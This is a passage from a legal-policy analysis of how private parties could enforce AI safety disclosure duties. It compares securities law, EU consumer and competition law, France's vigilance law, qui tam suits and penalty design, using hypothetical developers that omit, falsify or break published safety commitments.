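| Bought in the offering at $50, sold at $58 before the news | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Section 11 caps the amount paid at the offering price, so it treats the investor who paid $60 as having paid $50. Rule 10b-5 has no such limit. But the investor who bought in the offering must prove reliance under that rule, because judges generally don't apply *Basic* to shares that had no market yet. Her damages under the rule also can't exceed the gap between the price she paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth emerged.

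The two standards differ most when the misstatement is an honest mistake. If C's staff sincerely believed that the test had taken place, investors could not recover under Rule 10b-5, and SB 53's ban on false statements would also exempt C if the belief was reasonable. C would still be liable under Section 11, but its directors might avoid liability if the evaluator had wrongly confirmed the test to them in writing. If C had written "we believe we follow" the framework, *Omnicare* would have protected a sincere belief, though probably not one that C had formed without checking.

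If everyone who bought in the offering still held their shares, C would owe them $500 million, compared with at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. But if the price had settled at $52 instead of $45, they would have recovered nothing under Section 11.

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83, so each dollar by which the shares were below that price when investors sued could cost it up to $980 million. Trading opened at $111.50, and a fall from there to $90 would create no Section 11 damages. Investors who bought on the exchange may also have trouble tracing their shares to the offering. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so shares from outside the offering could mix with the new ones immediately.

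These sums also depend on class actions, since few investors would sue alone over $5 a share. In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer delay an offering because the company required shareholders to arbitrate their claims. A developer that could lawfully require arbitration might avoid most of the cost.

### A share price is a poor measure of danger

Investors recover the value their shares lost, which may have little to do with how much danger the public faced. A developer that skips a test saves money and releases its model sooner. If its share price doesn't fall when this becomes public, investors recover nothing under either claim, however dangerous the model is.

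Safety precautions can also lower a developer's share price. Anthropic warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. If a developer secretly stopped training for safety reasons while telling investors that its next model was on schedule, the investors could sue for being misled about the pause.

The share price is least informative about the largest disasters. A share can't fall below zero, so shareholders lose the same amount whether an accident costs as much as the company is worth or a hundred times more. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, most of the uninsured cost would fall on people who own no shares.

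Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harms to the public only where they might become costs to the company. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" on AI's harms to everyone else. A transparency report is closer to that than a prospectus, but a shareholder's lawsuit would not make a developer publish one. Claims under either standard usually end with the company paying people who bought its shares at the wrong time, and its current shareholders ultimately bear the expense.

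## Europe: associations, competitors and published vigilance plans

Investors who sue over a false safety statement may recover money, but they can't make the company publish anything. In Europe, the claimant in a disclosure case is often an organisation, such as a consumer association, a trade union or a competitor, and it usually asks for a court order instead of money. It often doesn't have to show that it lost anything or that anyone believed a false statement. The EU's AI Act gives these organisations few public documents to sue over, because developers send most of their safety documents to a regulator. A 2017 French law requires published plans much like SB 53's frameworks, and a postal workers' union has used it to make a company revise its plan.

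### Which documents the public can see

The AI Act covers AI systems, such as chatbots and recruitment tools, and the general-purpose models that many of them run on. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

| Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Summary of the content used to train the model | The public |
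| Technical documentation, including how the developer tested the model | The AI Office, on request |
| Information on what the model can and can't do | Companies that build products on the model |
| Reports of serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Safety framework and model report, for developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
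| Notice that a person is talking to an AI | Users |

Under the Code of Practice, a developer has to publish summaries of its safety documents only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developer A, which released its model without a transparency report, might therefore have complied with EU law.

The public summary of training content is meant mainly to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, but outsiders would struggle to check it. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can learn from a text without repeating it, so questioning the finished model reveals little about its training data. They suggest that errors in the summary may come to light only through complaints from consumers, data workers or data suppliers.

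### Who can fine a developer and who can only complain

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53. But the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which California's Attorney General doesn't have to prove when a document is missing.

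National authorities enforce many of the rules on AI systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in July 2026, expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, even if they are not a customer or a victim. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act doesn't expressly entitle the complainant to a decision, and it provides no way to go to court if the authority doesn't respond.

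Complaints about general-purpose models are more restricted, because the Act gives only companies that build products on a model the right to complain about it to the AI Office. A watchdog like the Midas Project could still write to the Office, but as an ordinary member of the public. A panel of independent scientists can send the Office formal alerts about dangerous models.

The Act contains no express right for a private person to sue. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, under which judges could have ordered companies to hand over evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a breach had caused the harm. It announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Private claimants therefore have to use other laws.

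### Consumer associations and the Representative Actions Directive

The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations, mostly consumer associations, sue companies that break any of a long list of EU laws. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to that list (European Commission, *Article 110*).

An association can seek an injunction if a company's breach harms or may harm the collective interests of consumers. It doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault, and no consumer has to sign up. If the association presents the evidence it can reasonably obtain, the judge can order the company to hand over more. Countries may require the association to warn the company first and give it two weeks to stop.

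An association can also seek refunds or compensation for consumers, but only if another law already entitles them to the money. The Directive supplies only the procedure, and the AI Act gives consumers no such right. So an association could get an order making a chatbot company display its AI notice, but it would need a national consumer or contract law to get anyone's subscription refunded. The association gets no share of a penalty and generally pays the company's legal costs if it loses.

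The requirement of harm to consumers is easier to meet for some of the Act's duties than for others. A missing AI notice or an unlabelled deepfake plainly affects consumers, but a gap in technical documentation that only the AI Office may read does not directly affect them. An association could argue that an untested model endangers all consumers, and that Article 110 lists the whole Act without excluding the duties on models. The developer would answer that the Act makes the Commission the sole enforcer of those duties.

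The Digital Omnibus mainly changed when associations can sue. According to Leaseurope (2026), the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules on high-risk AI built into products will apply from August 2028. The chatbot notice requirement was not delayed and has applied since August 2026. Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that developers had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to content generated by systems already on the market, so associations can now enforce that duty too.

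The consumer group BEUC complained that the amendments create "dangerous loopholes", according to MLex's *EU's simplified AI rulebook creates 'dangerous loopholes,’ consumer group warns*. But the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments kept the clause that leaves EU consumer protection law unaffected. The amendments also ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without consent. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) preserves individuals' remedies under national law against that conduct.

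### Germany: suing a company for breaking another law

Competitors and associations can also sue under national unfair-competition laws. Under Germany's law, breaching another statute is unfair if that statute is partly meant to regulate market conduct in the interests of market participants and the breach is likely to harm those interests noticeably. This resembles the "unlawful" branch of California's Unfair Competition Law, but a German claimant doesn't have to have lost money. A German competitor can sue over a missing document, without showing the false or misleading statement that a US competitor needs under the Lanham Act.

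A case usually begins with a letter demanding that the company stop the violation and promise to pay a penalty if it repeats it. If the letter is justified, the company normally pays the sender's legal fees. This led to complaints, like those about Proposition 65, that lawyers were sending letters to collect fees. Since 2020, competitors have not been able to recover these fees when the violation is a missing online notice or label. If the company disobeys a court injunction, the judge can fine it up to €250,000 per breach, payable to the state.

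For years it was unclear whether such suits could enforce an EU regulation that has its own regulators. The leading cases concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In 2012 the German consumer federation vzbv sued Facebook, now Meta, over the games in its App Center. According to heise online's *BGH*, Meta claimed the right to pass users' email addresses and other data to game providers. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes how the case went twice to the EU Court of Justice:

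- In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20, 2022), the Court held that countries may let consumer associations sue over GDPR breaches without instructions from any user. The association doesn't have to identify a user whose rights the company violated.
- In 2024 it held that failing to give users the required information can be enough for such a suit.

The Court ruled on suits by competitors in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024). One German pharmacist sued another who sold medicines on Amazon, arguing that the seller had not obtained customers' consent to use their health data. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't prevent countries from allowing competitors to sue over violations of it.

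Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) applied these rulings in three judgments on 27 March 2025. In *App-Zentrum III* (2025), it confirmed that vzbv could sue over Facebook's inadequate information without a mandate from any user, and found that Facebook had unfairly withheld information material to consumers. In the pharmacy cases, it held that the GDPR's protection of health data regulates market conduct, so a competitor can sue over a breach. Bird & Bird's *German Court Rules That Data Protection Breaches Can Be Prosecuted* concludes that enforcement is no longer limited to the data protection authorities.

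A competitor that had published its training-data summary could make the same argument against a rival that had not, saying that the summary lets copyright holders and other market participants protect their interests and that skipping it gives the rival an unfair advantage. The AI Act does not mention competitors' suits, but the Court allowed them under the GDPR, which does not mention them either. The rival's best answer is again the Commission's exclusive power over models.

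In 2025 the consumer association for North Rhine-Westphalia tried to use German law to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. The association did not have to prove a loss, but a Cologne court refused to order Meta to stop because it thought the training was probably lawful.

### Misleading the "average consumer"

When a company publishes something false, claimants can sue under the national laws that implement the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A practice is misleading if it is likely both to deceive the average consumer, a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, and to lead that person to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An association doesn't have to produce a real customer who believed the statement.

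Intent doesn't matter either. The Hungarian cable company UPC once gave a customer the wrong dates for his last bill. In 2015 the EU Court ruled that this could be a misleading practice, even though it was a mistake and involved only one customer.

The Directive also bans a list of practices outright, whatever their effect on consumers. Several could apply to an AI developer, including falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct or falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved its product. If a developer falsely advertised that it had signed the Code of Practice, an association would only have to prove that the developer made the claim and had not signed.

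Under a separate rule in the Directive, a developer that signs the code and then breaks it commits a misleading practice if it tells consumers that it is bound by the code, the broken commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect consumers' decisions. A promise to "aim" for outside testing would not qualify. A firm promise might, although the Code of Practice allows exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluators.

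Individual consumers can sue for money, but they face more of the obstacles that American plaintiffs face. In Germany, they can claim damages only if the company acted intentionally or negligently and an unfair practice led them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. They can't claim damages under the unfair-competition law merely because the company broke another statute.

### France's vigilance law

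France's duty of vigilance law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each must publish a plan for preventing serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment in its own business and among its regular suppliers. It must also carry out the plan effectively and publish a report on how it did so. SB 53 imposes similar duties to publish and follow frontier AI frameworks.

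The plan must contain five things: a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks, regular assessments of subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to reduce the risks, a system for receiving warnings, and a way to monitor whether the measures work.

Anyone with a legitimate interest in the case can send the company a formal notice. If the company does not comply within three months, that person can ask a judge to order it to comply, with a payment for each day of delay if necessary. The French parliament also wanted civil fines of up to €10 million, but in 2017 the Constitutional Council struck them down because the duties were too vague to justify punishment. It left the court orders in place, so a judge can still explain what a vague duty requires before anyone has to pay for breaching it.

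Claimants have often failed because of problems with the notice. Morgan Lewis (2024) reports that judges rejected suits against the water company Suez and the oil company TotalEnergies for this reason. An appeal court revived a climate suit against TotalEnergies in 2024.

### The union that sued the post office

SUD PTT, a union of postal and telecoms workers, was the first claimant to win a full judgment. In 2020 and 2021 it sent three notices to La Poste, the French postal company, which has more than 230,000 employees, about the gaps in its vigilance plan. The union sued in December 2021, and La Poste answered that its plan already met the law's requirements.

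The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, in its *Jugement rendu le 05 Décembre 2023* (2023), ruled mostly on the content of the plan. The judges examined the latest version, which La Poste had published after the suit began, and found four parts inadequate:

- **The risk map.** La Poste listed risks in very general terms, such as discrimination by sex, age or disability, without explaining what in its business might cause them. It ranked them only after counting the effect of its existing precautions, so nearly everything came out as minor or under control.
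- **The checks on subcontractors.** La Poste had real procedures, but they didn't follow from the map. It tested drivers for alcohol although the map mentioned no road risks, while the map left out illegal employment, a known problem among its subcontractors.
- **The warning system.** The law requires companies to design it together with the unions. La Poste had shown them slides about a system it had already built, and it had no minutes to prove any discussion.
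- **The monitoring.** La Poste published figures on absenteeism, carbon emissions and women in management, but these did not show whether its precautions worked.

The judges ordered La Poste to fix all four. They let it keep a detailed map confidential, but the published version had to identify precisely which risks its activities created.

The union also lost several claims. The judges refused to make La Poste publish a list of its suppliers, because the list might cover thousands of companies and a plan could work without it. They also refused to order the specific measures the union wanted against harassment and illegal subcontracting, saying they could require La Poste to include suitable measures but could not choose them. They rejected the union's request for a daily payment of €50,000 because La Poste was improving its plan each year.

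La Poste appealed, partly because the government had never issued a decree explaining how to apply the law, according to its *Duty of vigilance* (2024). The Cour d'appel de Paris upheld all four orders in its *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025). It clarified that a company can summarise its risks and doesn't have to publish every one, but must identify the most serious ones precisely and separately from its precautions. La Poste had to pay the union €5,000 towards its costs at each stage. The case had taken almost five years from the first notice.

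This reasoning could apply closely to AI. A developer might report that its model gave dangerous answers to 2 of 100 pathogen questions with its safeguards on, but leave out that it gave 20 without them. The Paris judges objected to a similar omission, because a reader who sees only the remaining risk can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

### The first damages

SUD PTT did not ask for damages, and the judges noted that the vigilance law's separate liability provision was irrelevant to the case. Under that provision, a claimant must prove a fault in the plan or its execution, a harm, and a causal link between them.

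The first claimants to succeed were former workers at a Turkish subsidiary of the cosmetics company Yves Rocher. The subsidiary had dismissed many employees during a union campaign in 2018. In March 2026 a Paris court held the French parent liable, according to *The Yves Rocher Judgment* by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen. The parent was at fault because its plans covered risks at suppliers but left out its own subsidiaries. Yves Rocher argued that a better plan would at most have improved the chance of preventing the dismissals. The court disagreed because the company had long known about hostility to unions in Turkey, and its intervention after the dismissals showed that it had the power to act.

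The sums were small. Of 81 former workers, 72 had already settled and could not claim again. Six of the other nine received €8,000 each, and their union received €40,000. Bright and colleagues report that critics think the judges came close to presuming causation from a defective plan. If other courts follow the ruling, victims of an AI disaster in a country with a similar law might have to prove only that the developer could have foreseen the danger and acted on it, not exactly what it would have done with a better framework.

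In June 2026 a Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to revise its vigilance plan within six months to include the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. *French court orders TotalEnergies to include customer emissions in climate vigilance plan* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026) reports that environmental groups brought the case and the City of Paris joined them. They also wanted the company to stop new oil and gas projects and cut production. As in La Poste's case, the judges refused to choose the company's measures. They will, however, check the revised plan in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *TotalEnergies sommé par la justice de prendre en compte ses émissions indirectes* (2026). La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026) reports that TotalEnergies has appealed.

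### What European groups could do about Developers A, B and C

The vigilance law's threshold is based on the number of employees, and leading AI developers can be worth a great deal while employing few people. Mistral, France's best-known developer, was far below the threshold in 2025. But suppose a country applied the French rules to frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports, and a group campaigning for AI safety had a legitimate interest in suing.

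Against Developer A, which published no report, the group would only have to send a notice and wait three months. If A still had not published, a judge could order it to do so and impose a daily penalty for further delay. As with the Steel Company's overdue chemical forms, A could avoid the order by publishing before the deadline. The group would then have the report but receive no compensation.

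Developer C promised outside testing and skipped it. SUD PTT lost its claim that La Poste had not carried out its plan, partly because some of the measures the union complained about were not in the plan. C's promise is in its published framework, so a judge could hold C to it. But C could drop the promise from its next framework, and a judge who examined the latest version, as in La Poste's case, might find nothing to enforce.

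The French law has no separate ban on false statements, so a group would do better to challenge Developer B's false pathogen figure under consumer law. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a judge can require a company to prove a factual claim and treat it as false if the proof is inadequate. B would then have to produce its test records or risk losing, whereas an American claimant would have to obtain the records and prove the figure wrong. The group would still have to show that the figure was likely to affect what an average consumer bought, which would be easier if B had used it in advertisements.

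## Designing a workable private right to enforce AI safety disclosures

A postal union sued La Poste and made it rewrite its vigilance plan, though the union hadn't lost any money and was awarded only its legal costs. A legislature that wants outsiders to enforce AI safety disclosures could copy that arrangement or any of the others in this table.

| Law | Who may sue | Fault | Reliance | Injury | Remedy | Filter against weak suits |
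|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Attorney General | Not for missing documents; reasonable good-faith statements exempt | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General's discretion |
| SB 243 (chatbots) | Injured person | No | No, but causation | Yes | Injunction; $1,000 or actual damages | Injury |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Anyone who lost money | No | Yes for false statements; unsettled for missing documents | Lost money or staff time | Refund, injunction | Lost money |
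| Federal food act | Government | No | No | No | Fine, prison | Prosecutors' discretion |
| Lanham Act | Business that lost sales or reputation | No | Customers must be likely to be misled | Yes | Injunction, profits, up to triple damages | Commercial interest |
| Proposition 65 | Any person | Must know of the exposure | No | No | Injunction, quarter of the penalty, fees | Notice, certificate of merit, state takeover |
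| Truth in Lending | Borrower | No, but a defence for some errors | Not for statutory damages | Not for statutory damages | Fixed sums, fees | Class cap, 60-day correction |
| Illinois biometric law | Person whose data a company took | Negligence for fixed sums | No | No | $1,000 or $5,000, fees | One recovery per person |
| Toxic chemical reporting act | Any person | No | No | Yes, in federal court | Injunction, penalty to the Treasury | 60-day notice |
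| D.C. consumer law | Public-interest group | No | No | No | Injunction, damages to consumers | Link to consumers' interests |
| Section 11 | Buyer of registered shares | No | Usually no | Fall in share price | Loss below the offering price | Tracing, time limits |
| Rule 10b-5 | Any buyer or seller of the shares | Intent or recklessness | Yes, often presumed | Yes | Loss the falsehood caused | Strict pleading rules |
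| German competition law | Competitors, associations | No | No | No | Court order | Limits on recovering fees |
| French vigilance law | Anyone with a legitimate interest | Not for an order | No | No | Court order, daily payments | Three-month notice |

The laws that require claimants to prove the least usually limit who can sue or what they can win. Illinois's biometric law at first had few such limits, which exposed White Castle to potentially enormous damages. Proposition 65 is the only law here that gives a share of the penalty to people with no personal stake in the breach, and it also has the most requirements for screening lawsuits.

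### Missing documents and broken promises

Legislators could limit private suits to missing documents, because Developer A's missing report is much easier to prove than Developer B's false figure or Developer C's skipped test. Such suits would be cheap, and the judge wouldn't have to decide how dangerous a model is, the kind of question that raised constitutional problems for some Proposition 65 warnings.

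The drawback is that A could then meet its duty to private claimants with a page of generalities. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out in 2025 that SB 53 doesn't stop a company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. Only the Attorney General could sue B and C, and he would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and his suspicions.

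A middle course would let private claimants sue over false figures and broken promises only if they have inside evidence at the outset, such as an auditor's published finding. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Illinois will require audits, and California has passed laws since SB 53 under which a state agency will set up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models.

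Developers choose and pay the auditors. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects auditors under the Illinois law to compete to cause their customers the least difficulty. If an audit finding also allowed private suits, developers would have another reason to pick a lenient auditor. Licensing might help. The bill text in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would have the Commerce Department license the organisations that assess the largest developers and let it revoke a licence for lack of independence.

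### Any person, a group, a competitor or a user

Letting any person sue is the best fit for AI safety disclosures, because a catastrophe could hurt people who never used the model. But it would also attract lawyers who scan websites for missing paragraphs. Many claimants would have to sue in state court, since some federal judges would find that they had suffered no injury.

Accrediting groups in advance, as European countries do, spares judges from examining each claimant's motives. But a group might need accreditation from the same official whose inaction it wants to make up for, and few groups could afford the litigation.

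Competitors have the money and expertise to sue, but suing invites scrutiny of their own reports. A judge would also have to keep the competitor's engineers away from the defendant's files.

Users are the most familiar claimants in consumer law, but they have little use for AI safety disclosures. Shen and colleagues cite research finding that most people can neither understand nor use the mass of information that disclosure laws produce. Users may also have signed away their right to go to court. The AI LEAD Act, a pending Senate bill on product liability, would ban some such contract terms, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A private right to enforce safety disclosures would need a similar ban.

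### Insiders who sue on the state's behalf

B's employees are the people most likely to know that its true figure was 20. Congress wrote the False Claims Act with such insiders in mind in 1863, when contractors were cheating the Union army. The Act lets a private person sue on the federal government's behalf over false claims for its money. The insider files the complaint in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The insider normally gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

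The insider must prove that the company acted "knowingly", which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth but not ordinary carelessness. In a 2023 case about the drug prices that the supermarket company SuperValu reported, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this depends on what the company actually believed at the time, so it can't rely on a reasonable interpretation that its lawyers thought of later. A developer with an ambiguous framework would face the same test under a law modelled on this one.

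The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. In *Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this test demanding and said a claim is probably weak if the government kept paying after it learned the truth.

Suppose a federal agency pays AI developer B $10 million under a contract that requires an accurate transparency report. If an executive saw that the true figure was 20 and approved a report that said 2, B could owe $30 million plus penalties under the False Claims Act, and the insider who sued would normally get at least $4.5 million. If a clerk mistyped the number, B would owe nothing under the act. If the agency learned the true figure and kept paying, the claim would probably fail.

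Without a government contract there is no false claim for payment, so a state would have to write its own version of the False Claims Act that lets insiders sue for the civil penalty. Since 2004, California has let workers sue for labour-law penalties owed to the state, and under a 2024 reform they keep 35%. An AI version would need a different materiality test, such as whether the error could change an official's or outside expert's view of the risk. It would also have to omit the federal act's restriction on suits based on facts already made public, because a report's absence from a website is a public fact.

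The share of the penalty would also help claimants establish standing in federal court. The group in *Steel Co.* lost partly because all the penalties went to the Treasury. Two years later, in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens*, the Supreme Court held that a False Claims Act claimant has standing because the government has assigned them part of its claim. A state could probably give its claimants standing by assigning them part of its penalty in the same way.

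Rewards also have drawbacks. An employee might let a violation grow before reporting it, or copy files that explain how to make a pathogen. False Claims Act cases often stay secret for years, and by then a developer would have replaced the model. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that the act's private suits are unconstitutional because the claimant exercises executive power without a proper appointment. The ruling, which went to appeal, concerns federal officers, so its reasoning would not directly threaten a state law.

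### Mistakes

Strict liability works well for missing documents. A developer controls its website and its release date, and a screenshot could prove that a document was missing, whereas proving carelessness would require the company's emails. The objection is that strict liability treats a failed upload like deliberate concealment. English food law addresses this problem with a due-diligence defence, under which the defendant must prove that it took reasonable care to avoid the offence.

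A private right to sue over false statements is harder to design. Without a good-faith defence, every number a developer publishes is a legal risk, and its lawyers will advise it to publish fewer. But a good-faith defence may let a careless developer escape liability. Much then depends on who has to prove good faith, which SB 53 leaves open. The Truth in Lending Act makes the lender prove its error was honest, and the same rule makes sense for AI because the developer holds the test records.

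The FRONTIER Act would be much more lenient toward developers on this point. It forbids only statements that a developer "knowingly" gets wrong, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The exemption adds little, since knowingly false statements are rarely made in good faith. The ban covers only transparency reports, not frameworks or interviews. The bill is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because even an immaterial false statement, such as a deliberately wrong release date, would violate it.

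### What a claimant would earn

Suppose a state copied Proposition 65's maximum penalty of $2,500 a day and its rule giving the claimant a quarter of the penalty, and Developer A published its report 90 days late. The penalty would be up to $225,000, and the claimant would get up to $56,250. A lawyer charging $500 an hour might need 60 hours to send the notice, file the suit and prove that the web page was empty. That would cost $30,000, which the claimant's share of the maximum penalty would cover.

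A suit over B's figure might take 800 hours of legal work and $100,000 in expert fees, or $500,000 in all. The claimant's quarter share of the penalty would cover about a ninth of that. Even if the judge orders B to pay a winning claimant's costs, the claimant needs about a 90% chance of winning to break even, because a losing claimant would recover nothing. If the penalty were $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation, the claimant's share would be $250,000 and the break-even chance would fall to 67%. California judges can also increase a fee award to reflect the risk of losing. With the original penalty, doubling the $500,000 award would lower the break-even chance to 47%.

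A share of the penalty is enough to reward people who spot missing documents, but only fee awards will pay for investigating false ones. The objection to fee awards is that lawyers took most of the settlement money under Proposition 65. A state could limit the lawyers' share by capping fees in missing-document cases, which need little work.

The claimant's return also depends on what happens if the developer corrects the breach. Here A's report was due on the day of release, and a claimant sent a notice soon afterwards.

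| What happens | Maximum penalty | Claimant's quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes on day 90 | $225,000 | $56,250 |
| A publishes on day 50, and the penalty stops growing | $125,000 | $31,250 |
| A publishes on day 50, and the law cuts the penalty to 30% | $37,500 | $9,375 |
| A publishes on day 50, and this cancels the claim | Nothing | Nothing |
| A publishes on day 600, with no cap | $1.5 million | $375,000 |
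| A publishes on day 600, with a $1 million cap | $1 million | $250,000 |

The argument for cancelling the claim once a developer corrects the violation is that the public wants the report more than the penalty, and gets it 40 days sooner. But if a correction leaves nothing for the person who sent the notice, few people will send one. A 50-day delay also matters more for some documents than others. A transparency report is most useful on the day the model comes out, while a late list of supported languages hurts nobody. A state could let developers correct minor omissions without penalty and reduce the penalty for a late report without cancelling it. California's 2024 labour-law reform takes the second approach, capping most penalties at 30% for employers who take reasonable steps to comply within 60 days of a notice.

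A $1 million cap would matter only after a very long delay. The low daily rate is the bigger problem, because a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $225,000 in about six minutes. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would be large enough to matter to that developer. But 90 days at that rate is $90 million, and a claimant's quarter share would be $22.5 million, enough to attract a lawyer to almost any defect. If the total were capped at $1 million, the developer would reach the cap on the first day and have no reason to hurry after that. It would be better to let the penalty grow with the developer's revenue and cap only the claimant's share, perhaps at $100,000.

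Two of Proposition 65's other filters would need adjusting. A certificate of merit adds little when a report is missing, because a dated screenshot proves the case, but it is useful when the claim is that a figure is false. Letting the state take over a suit allows one public lawyer to set a consistent policy, but a friendly official could take over a case to settle it cheaply. Laidlaw, which polluted the North Tyger River, asked its regulator to sue it for much the same reason. A takeover should therefore block the private suit only if the state pursues the case diligently and a judge approves any settlement. A missing report might also attract hundreds of claimants at once, so a state would need something like the False Claims Act's rule that only the first to file can proceed.

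### Trade secrets and redactions

A claimant may be unable to tell whether a required result is missing or redacted. A developer could use redactions to conceal a breach if judges can't see the redacted text. But giving judges access might let a company use a lawsuit to obtain a competitor's methods, or put instructions for making a weapon on a law firm's computers. Judges already protect commercial secrets by letting only the lawyers see documents or by reading them in private, but those methods are poorly suited to pathogen data.

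The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to justify each redaction, keep the hidden text for five years and send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department. Federal and participating state officials, but not private claimants, could challenge a redaction in an assessment of one of the largest developers, and the department would have to rule within 30 days. A state could extend the idea to private claimants by letting them ask a neutral expert with security clearance a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the developer's records match its published figure. Neither the claimant nor its lawyers would see the test.

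### The risk of too many suits

*The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1975) makes the classic economic argument against paying private enforcers. A government can save money by fining offenders heavily and catching only a few. Suppose a breach does $100,000 of harm. If the fine is $1 million and the state catches one offender in ten, offenders pay $100,000 on average, which matches the harm. If private enforcers keep the fine, $1 million attracts so many of them that they might catch nine in ten. Offenders then pay $900,000 on average, and companies will spend far too much avoiding a breach that does modest damage. Landes and Posner add that private enforcers pursue any profitable case, including trivial breaches that public officials could ignore.

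Splitting the penalty weakens the first argument, because enforcers respond to their share and companies to the whole sum. The economist Mitchell Polinsky also showed in 1980 that private enforcement can fall short, because private enforcers stop when another case would cost more than it earns, while a government can keep going at a loss if the harm is serious enough. The claim against B fits his argument, since a false figure about pathogens is serious and costs $500,000 to expose.

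There would also be few defendants. If ten large developers each released five models a year, claimants would have 50 transparency reports to check, far fewer than the products that Proposition 65 covers. The greater danger is that lawyers would search the same 50 reports for trivial omissions, so a private right should list the items that matter.

### The risk of vaguer promises

Another objection is specific to laws like SB 53, under which developers write the frameworks they must then follow. Claimants could sue over any firm promise, so C's lawyers would qualify its promise of outside testing in the next version. Private suits could therefore make frameworks easier to comply with but less informative to the public.

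Developers can already publish vague disclosures, even without the threat of private suits. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones framework" in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Some other developers still publish detailed frameworks, which suggests that customers, staff or public opinion give them reasons to be specific.

How much private suits would change this depends on the size of the penalty. If C thinks it has a 10% chance of missing a promised test, and the penalty is $225,000, the promise has an expected cost of $22,500 per model. No large developer would rewrite its framework over that amount. If the penalty were $1 million a day for 90 days, the expected cost would be $9 million, and C's lawyers would start adding qualifications to the promise.

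Minimum standards would limit how vague a framework could be. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to issue them. Bullock thinks New York could set some such standards through its rulemaking power under its own act, although he doubts that a state financial regulator could police Californian software companies as closely. Until minimum standards exist, the risk that developers will write vaguer frameworks to avoid suits is a good reason to limit suits over broken promises to those brought by public lawyers or based on an audit finding. That risk is a weak reason to limit suits over missing documents, because a developer can't avoid those by writing less firmly.

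### Bills in Congress

Federal legislation could make many of these choices moot. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, copies most of SB 53's duties but has stricter penalties. Each day of a violation would count as a separate violation, and smaller frontier developers could owe penalties too. The U.S. Attorney General could sue to enforce the act, as could state attorneys general who opt in to receive developers' reports, but customers, competitors and watchdogs could not. The only right to sue that the bill gives injured members of the public is against licensed auditors, for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

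Section 9 of the federal act would displace state disclosure duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois acts as examples of the laws it targets. Californians who could no longer base a state-law claim on a violation of SB 53 could try basing it on a violation of the federal act instead, because section 9 leaves generally applicable state laws alone. In *Rose*, the California Supreme Court allowed customers to base such a claim on a federal banking law. Developers would reply that Congress had chosen who should enforce the act.

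The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which for three years would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicted that preemption would most affect the same three state acts. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it would override so much else.

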